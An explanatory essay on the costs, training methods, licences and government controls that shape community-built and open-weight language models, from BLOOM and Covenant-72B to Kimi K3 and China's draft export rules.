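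| Weights | 176 billion | 70 billion | 32 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 50 billion |
| Operations | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^20 |
| Final run by the formula | $0.7 million | $12 million | $2 million | $1,400 |
| Licence for the weights | RAIL | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Training data | Released in part | Released, with code to rebuild it | Released | Described in detail |
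| Largest known run was bigger by | 6.5 times | 80 times | 450 times | 660,000 times |

BLOOM really cost more than the table gives, because BigScience used older chips. The French grant of supercomputer time was worth about €3 million.

Apertus, a public project, took sixteen times as many operations to train as BLOOM, but it was much further from the frontier when it came out. In the three years between them, the largest known training run had grown about two hundredfold.

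The four projects made decisions differently, and BigScience came closest to collective control. More than a thousand researchers took part, mostly as volunteers in working groups, and any three participants fluent in a language could have it added if they agreed to choose the sources. But the French state had fixed the budget that participants allocated, and most of them were already AI researchers.

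Ai2's staff decide how its models are trained. But outsiders have copies of the weights that Ai2 saved during training, so a group that dislikes a decision can resume from a copy saved before it and train differently. This is the closest thing to a fork in pretraining, and it is cheaper than starting again. Professional researchers also made the decisions for Apertus, without a vote by Swiss taxpayers. They left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if the owners opted out after the pages were collected.

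Kumaresan started Agaram alone, and Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane joined in June 2026. The public chose the model's name in a poll on the social network X that drew 226 replies. For four days in October, anyone could talk to an early version, and the team kept 534 messages with the senders' consent. Nearly half of visitors' messages in the first two days were in Tanglish, which is Tamil typed in Latin letters and often mixed with English. The team then rebuilt the fine-tuning to address the failures they saw.

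Agaram also shows what people can build on a tiny budget when they choose the goal themselves. Most models break Tamil words into many small pieces, called tokens. The open-weight model Qwen2.5 needs an average of 9.44 tokens per Tamil word, while Agaram needs 1.55 because the team designed its vocabulary for Tamil. On a standard test of translation between Tamil and English, Agaram scored higher than a version of Google's Gemma 4 with nearly twice as many effective weights. It also runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. However, it is weak on facts and doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. Kumaresan and colleagues warn people not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

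### Training over the internet

Each of the four projects used computers in one place. Some developers want to pool machines that belong to many people instead of using a data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the largest companies' practice of spreading a training run over several of their own data centres. The methods overlap, but a company can lay fast cables between its own data centres and trusts every machine in them.

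Ordinary training needs those cables because each group of cards works on its own batch of text, and after every step the groups exchange their proposed changes to every weight. A home connection uploads perhaps 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

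The remedy is to communicate less often and send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run of this kind, which produced a model with 72 billion weights from 1.1 trillion tokens. One round went like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights and trains alone for 30 steps on the text assigned to it.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is its proposed update.
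3. It compresses the update and uploads it to online storage.
4. A program called a validator scores the updates and selects the ones to use.
5. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average, so that all copies of the model are the same again.

To compress an update, each participant divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its rough value and 12 bits for its position:

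(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The upload is therefore 146 times smaller than the full update at 32 bits per number. For 72 billion weights it comes to about 2 gigabytes, which would take four or five minutes on that home connection. The participant stores the unsent part, shrinks it by 5 per cent and adds it to the next update, so that a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

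Because the copies communicate so seldom, they drift apart between rounds, and their average is a little worse than one shared model would have been. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which going from one participant to eight worsened the model as much as cutting the computing by a third. If the pattern continued, ten thousand participants would need six times as much computing as a data centre for the same result.

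### Participants who drop out or cheat

Nobody vetted the participants in the Covenant run, and they earned rewards through the Bittensor blockchain, so they had a reason to fake the work. The validator tests an update by measuring how well the model predicts some text before and after applying it. A cheat could pass this test by copying somebody else's update, so the validator also compares the improvement on text it assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. An honest participant's update should help more on the assigned text, and an update that does the opposite gets a negative score. The system also scales every update against the median size to keep a single very large one from wrecking the model.

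Dropouts are easier to deal with. The organisers kept slightly more participants active than each round needed, and a spare replaced any that dropped out.

These checks seem to have worked, since the model came close to matching Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2, but Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests, by up to 5.4 points. Llama 2 was also almost three years old by then, and far behind the frontier.

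Participation was open to anyone who could supply at least eight B200 cards, which is more computing power than most university departments have in one machine.

*Agora* (2026) describes a training run that owners of ordinary graphics cards could join. The company Pluralis organised the run and split the model into stages, so that each machine held only a few layers and passed its results to the next. This method suits larger models well because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the arithmetic each one does, so slow connections matter less. Over 40 days, 330 mostly consumer machines trained a model with 8.6 billion weights, at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a data centre.

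### The gap to frontier runs, and who owns the results

| Run | Organiser | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Who could join | Grok 4's run was bigger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants | 8,300 times |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 1,700 times |
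| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s | 1,050 times |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone | 19,000 times |

A large model can still perform poorly. Lidin and colleagues tested a copy of Consilience from its first training run, and it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

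Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as for frontier runs. It calculated that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends lasted, which it doubts. The methods could probably work at frontier scale, but somebody has to supply the machines. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what it took to train GPT-4 and a twenty-fifth of what it took to train Grok 4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would be enough to fund a frontier run, but its owners bought it to make money.

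Prime Intellect's choices cast doubt on training large models across scattered machines. For INTELLECT-2, it used hundreds of them for reinforcement learning on an existing model, which suits scattered machines because each can generate its attempts at problems independently. For the larger INTELLECT-3, it went back to a central cluster.

People who pool their machines to train a model don't necessarily control it. Lidin and colleagues released the Covenant weights, including checkpoints from partway through training, under an Apache licence, so anyone can use and change them. Contributors also received rewards, but the organisers chose the data, the design and the scoring rules, much as Ai2's staff do, and a participant who disagreed could only leave.

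In the Pluralis run, nobody ever held all the weights. Each contributor has one stage of the model, so she can't take the whole model unless she persuades the holders of every other stage to join her. This could be a sort of collective ownership, in which no member can act alone. It could also leave control with whoever runs the network, in which case contributors would have less power than someone who merely downloads Covenant-72B. The outcome depends more on the rules about access to the finished model than on the training method.

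Training without a data centre weakens one restraint on harmful models. Governments can find a large cluster and regulate its owner, but they would struggle to find hundreds of scattered contributors. This problem is mostly theoretical for now, because the Covenant run used about a twentieth of the AI Act's compute threshold.

### Whether falling costs will close the gap

People who hope for community models often reply that AI is getting cheaper very fast, which is true of the price of using it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell sixtyfold in 45 months, or about threefold a year.

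Neither figure measures the cost of training, and both assume a fixed level of performance, while performance at the frontier keeps rising. Suppose a community has $35 million a year for final training runs. Grok 4's run used 27 times as much computation as that would buy today. In three years, if chips keep improving at the present rate, the same money would buy 3.3 times as many operations, but frontier runs would have grown 125-fold, widening the gap to about a thousandfold.

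Falling costs make older frontier models affordable to train. With better chips alone, the community could afford a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight years. If better training methods also cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, the community could match Grok 4 in a little over two years. Leading companies would benefit just as much from those methods, so by then hardly anyone at the frontier would still be using a model of that quality.

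A developer can spend far less on computing than the leaders without falling equally far behind in ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing last year as MiniMax and Z.ai together, yet the best open models trail by months. Followers save a great deal by not having to discover what works, and they may also train on the output of the leaders' models. This is encouraging for a community that would be content to follow, but the leading companies still set the direction of the field, and a follower's costs would rise if those companies became better at keeping secrets.

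### What a cooperative of a million members would pay

The table divides the estimates above among the members of a hypothetical cooperative of a million people, formed to train a model they would own together. Figures that include research use the shares Denain and Wu found, from 22.6 per cent for MiniMax to 9.6 per cent for OpenAI.

| What the members pay for | Total | Each member pays |
|---|---|---|
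| Everything the Agaram team bought | $13,900 | 1.4 cents |
| A final run like that of Apertus | $12 million | $12 |
| A final run for a model with K3's active weights | $35 million | $35 |
| The same, with research computing | $155–365 million | $155–365 |
| A final run as large as Grok 4's | $940 million | $940 |
| The same, with research computing | $4.1–9.8 billion | $4,100–9,800 |
| Anthropic's computing for a year, at its latest rate | $40 billion | $40,000 |

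Employing a hundred engineers at $300,000 each would cost $30 a year for each of a million members, though the best-known researchers earn many times that salary. Running the finished model would be a separate expense.

If a million members each paid $20 a month, the price of a common chatbot subscription, the cooperative would have $240 million a year. That is more than MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research computing in the periods that Denain and Wu examined. Both companies have raised their spending since, but a million members could plausibly pay for a good open model, though they couldn't pay for a frontier one. Matching Grok 4's final training run would cost each member $940. Because that cost grows 3.5-fold annually, keeping up would take about $3,300 each the next year and $11,500 the year after.

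The harder problem may be keeping a million members. If the cooperative released its weights under a free licence, anyone could stop paying and still download the model. Copyleft wouldn't help, because it requires people to share their improvements but not to contribute to the cost of training. The cooperative could keep the weights private and sell hosted access, but that would deny everyone else the freedoms its members had wanted. And as long as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai give away models that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, many people would reasonably question paying $20 a month. The cooperative's best option would be to make something those companies have little reason to make, as Agaram's team did with Tamil, and for that it might need only a few thousand members.

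## Who decides whether open releases continue

A few thousand people can pay for a Tamil model, but anyone who wants a large general-purpose one has to rely on what a company releases. Software users also depend on developers, but less so because they can fork the code. After MongoDB changed its licence, anyone could continue developing the last AGPL version, because the code was complete and further work on it needed only programmers. People can fork an open-weight model too, but somebody has to pay for more training to improve it.

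### Why a forked model falls behind

Suppose a university downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 and fine-tuned it to draft legal documents in Portuguese. Three months later Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and by 5 November the new weights were on Hugging Face. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the new model is the same size as K3. Moonshot had improved it with more reinforcement learning on coding, 3D creation, financial research and long-running tasks, but the university's copy of K3 would have none of these improvements.

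The maintainers of a forked program would review such an update change by change. Each change is readable text, usually with a note on its purpose, so the maintainers can copy the ones they want and adapt any that conflict with their own work. If the original developer stopped publishing changes, the maintainers could write their own.

The university could try something similar by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and adding the difference to its own copy:

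new fork = old fork + (K3.1 Pro − K3)

Developers merge models this way, and it can work when the models share a starting point. But the difference consists of trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell which of them improve coding or which will damage the model's Portuguese. It would be safer to start from K3.1 Pro and repeat the fine-tuning, which takes little compute if the university only trained an adapter. Either way, the university needs Moonshot to release the new weights. If Moonshot had kept them private, the university would have had to pay for its own reinforcement learning and invent the tasks.

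A developer can also remove abilities from the next release. Moonshot said it had cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by reducing the hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). There are good safety reasons for this, but a firm that used K3 to look for flaws in its own network might prefer the old model. The firm can keep its copy, but it will miss the new release's other improvements.

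### Moonshot's licences from K2 to K3

Moonshot has also changed the licence terms for its models. Willison (2026) quotes the clauses that Moonshot and Mistral added to the MIT licence, and Moonshot publishes the full K3 licence with the model.

| Release | Terms for large users |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Display "Kimi K2" in a commercial product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
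| Mistral's Devstral 2, December 2025 | No rights at all if the company's monthly revenue is over $20 million |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | The same as K2, with the new name |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The same display rule, and a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company sells hosted access to models and its group's revenue is over $20 million in twelve months |

Some people online were already calling the display rule incompatible with the Open Source Definition by the Monday after the licence appeared, when Maffulli (2025) asked an Open Source Initiative mailing list about it in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. A company could satisfy that rule with a line of text, but under the K3 licence a large host has to negotiate with Moonshot, which can refuse.

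The $20 million revenue threshold for K3 hosts is much lower than it looks, because it covers a year, while K2's covers a month, and it counts everything the company and its affiliates earn from any source. A cloud company with billions in revenue therefore needs an agreement even if only a handful of its customers want K3, while a small host with $5 million in revenue doesn't. The licence exempts internal use, so a hospital chain that runs K3 only for its own staff doesn't need an agreement, however much it earns. It also exempts gateways that only pass requests to other hosts, and products that use the model only inside a particular feature.

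The requirement for a separate agreement also covers "derivative works". A large cloud company that wanted to sell access to the university's Portuguese fork would therefore need Moonshot's agreement, and the university could not waive this requirement. Moonshot thus keeps some control over forks of K3, whereas the original developer of a free program has no control over its forks. American courts might not enforce the clause if nobody owns copyright in the weights, but a large host that wants Moonshot's cooperation on future models has reason to sign anyway.

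People who use Kimi through a host may have fewer rights than those who download it. Databricks, an American data company, offers Kimi models under terms that forbid customers from using the models, their derivatives or their output to build a competing model. The Kimi K3 licence has no such ban, so a customer who wants to develop a successor to K3 would do better to download the weights.

### Why developers give models away, and why they stop

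Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company released the weights of later ones. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that an open release brings a Chinese startup attention, which helps it find investors and staff. Chinese developers are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Releasing the weights lets other companies serve those users.

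Other companies that host an open model also keep the revenue from it. A host pays for machines and electricity, while the developer has to recover the cost of training as well. MongoDB made the same complaint about cloud providers. A clause in Moonshot's K3 license lets the company ask the largest hosts for a share of their revenue and leaves the model free for nearly everyone else. That seems a reasonable bargain, since Moonshot has to pay for the development of K4.

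The bargain weakens one of the main protections that open weights give users. When DeepSeek raised its price in August, its customers could buy the same model elsewhere. Moonshot, however, could use its agreements to stop large hosts from undercutting it. Most hosts matched Moonshot's price on K3's release day, though their costs may have been high because the model was new and hard to run.

Other developers have not followed Moonshot. Willison noted in July 2025 that Z.ai released its GLM models under the plain MIT licence and Alibaba released its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction from Moonshot. Its licence for the original V3 had use restrictions, but it released later models under the MIT licence. Mistral barred large companies from using Devstral 2 but released the smaller Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0 on the same day.

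Some companies have changed their minds about releasing weights. When Meta's Llama models had little serious competition among open models, Meta could attach its own conditions to them. In April 2025 Willison thought competition had made the Llama licence a liability, because it was just restrictive enough to make people choose something else. By July he considered the Chinese models clearly better. Epoch AI's 2026 list shows Meta's strongest tested model as available only through hosted access.

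OpenAI, by contrast, released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. A week earlier, Willison had wondered whether it was delaying the release until the model could beat the new Chinese ones. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, and the American startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December. None of these companies has promised to release the weights of its next model.

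### China's draft export controls

A government can stop a whole country's developers from releasing weights. On 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the American security think tank CNAS. In a speech at a Shanghai conference on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

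Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them, though many people took the speech as a promise that open releases would continue. Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people. He considers cyberattacks on China a more plausible reason.

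If Webster is right, the open releases could end as the models approach the frontier. More capable models are more useful, including to attackers, and Beijing cannot recall them once they are released.

In Announcement No. 48, a draft published on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of controlled exports (商务部, or Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Comments closed on 15 November, but a registration rule took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, which includes licensing them for use abroad.

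The registration form has fields for the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. These fields suit a sale to one foreign company better than an open release, where anyone with an internet connection can be a recipient.

The draft would control large models that pass any of three thresholds, according to a post by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists them:

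- more than 10^26 operations of training
- more than 2 trillion weights
- capability among the top ten in the world

K3 and K3.1 Pro, with about 2.8 trillion weights, exceed the second threshold. They are probably well below the first, which is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Assuming six operations per active weight per token, K3 would have reached it only after pretraining on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2. The third threshold is the most troublesome for users because it would always apply to the models they most want, however cheap training became.

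Models of any size trained on what the state classes as "core data" could not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" would face restrictions.

For now, the draft is generous to open releases. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, which are approved practically on application, and that the controls would not cover technology that is already public. But the spokesperson also said China would ban the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps to find software flaws. Moonshot announced its cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills a week after the draft came out. The draft may not have prompted that cut, but it gives any Chinese developer a reason to make similar ones.

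The controls don't cover hosted access. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, published the ministry's explanation that setting up a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, while letting foreigners use it through an app or website does not. This distinction makes sense for an export rule, since the ministry is concerned with the technology leaving China, but it also lets developers avoid the controls by keeping the weights and selling access.

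So far the releases have continued. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that people could download Z.ai's new model less than a week after the announcement, and Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights while the consultation was still open. The CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording is odd, because the announcement asks companies only to register, and registering does not itself grant a right. If officials treat registration as permission, they can already refuse to let a company release its model.

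### The American debate after Kimi K3

The United States can restrict who uses Chinese models, but it has little power over whether Chinese companies release them. K3 set off heated debates in Silicon Valley (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*), and American officials considered a ban. By mid-October they had neither imposed one nor put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

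Congress was considering two narrower measures, neither of which had become law by then. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Department of Defense from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The Senate's ban would also cover models substantially derived from the restricted ones by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. Like a copyleft condition, the ban would pass from each version to the next. An American company could train K3 for another year, and the Pentagon still could not use the result if enough of K3 remained in it. Zhou expects such rules to discourage firms that sell to the government from using Chinese models at all.

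Moonshot's new licence may make a wider ban easier, because a large company that wants to host K3 needs a contract with Moonshot, and a government can forbid companies from signing one. An American company that downloads a model under the MIT licence never has to deal with its developer.

The US government can also make the next model harder to train. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that it issued rules in November restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers. American companies can do the same without a law. Zhou describes new measures that Anthropic took in October against distillation of its models. Anthropic says they cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese developers have relied on this extracted reasoning, their open models could improve more slowly.

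The American government has much more direct power over American models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. A similar order could prevent an American company from releasing weights, but it would come too late for weights people had already downloaded.

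### Dependence on a few suppliers, or competition between them

Many governments are building on open models that they do not control. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Nineteen teams started from someone else's open weights, and four more did this and also trained from scratch, so more than half of the 40 projects rely on an outside developer for at least part of their work.

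CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopted Chinese open models uncritically, it would only replace one dependence with another. An article in Lawfare compares the models to the cheap Chinese telephone equipment that Ethiopia bought twenty years ago, after which the country needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover its bargaining position. The comparison is useful but too harsh on open weights, because anyone with the storage can copy K3 and run it on Nvidia, Huawei or Alibaba chips, while Ethiopia could not copy its telephone exchanges. K3's users still depend on its developer for the next model.

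The more hopeful view is that no single company can end the supply of open models. When Meta kept its best model closed, developers could switch to Qwen, Kimi or GLM. If Moonshot made its terms too strict, its users could move to Z.ai. Some companies will always be behind, and they have good reasons to give their models away because they need attention and have few paying customers to lose. Chip makers have their own reason to support these companies, and Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI.

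This is a good answer to the worry that one company will change its mind. Several companies already have, and the supply of open models has still grown. But the same reasoning suggests that each company will become less generous as it succeeds, as Moonshot did between K2 and K3. Users may have to keep moving to whichever developer is still trying to get noticed.

Competition offers much less protection against governments. The strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese developers, and the Chinese government could stop all of them from releasing more. Mistral, Amazon and Reflection AI would still be free to release theirs, but they would be under less pressure to do so because they would only have to beat the last models the Chinese developers had released.

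Open releases will therefore probably continue in some form, but how far they trail the frontier will probably vary. A sensible government or cooperative would plan for a year or two in which the best new models stay closed. Users have little say in these decisions, although the ministry did invite public comments by email, fax or post. Most developers do less to consult the public.

### What released copies guarantee if releases stop

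If no developer ever released another large model, the university could keep running K3 for as long as it had suitable computers. The K3 licence has no end date and no clause that lets Moonshot withdraw it, and stricter terms on a later model would not change it. The same is true of models under the MIT and Apache licences. China's draft controls do not cover published technology, so they would not apply to K3 either.

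The university could still fine-tune its copy and share the result, and other researchers could check its work on the same weights. Small hosts could offer K3 to people without their own hardware, and large hosts could too if they had an agreement with Moonshot. But hosts might lose interest as the model aged. If only a few people wanted it, each user would have to pay more, because the GPUs cost money even when idle.

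People who have a copy of a model may still be barred from using it in some places. If the House bill became law, federal agencies would have to remove software built on Chinese models, even if they had relied on it for years and the weights still worked.

K3 would also lack information about laws passed after its training. The university could supply new laws with each question or train the model on them, but giving K3 the general ability of newer closed models would cost more. Users would have to pool money for further training to close part of that gap, but they could start from K3 without Moonshot's permission.
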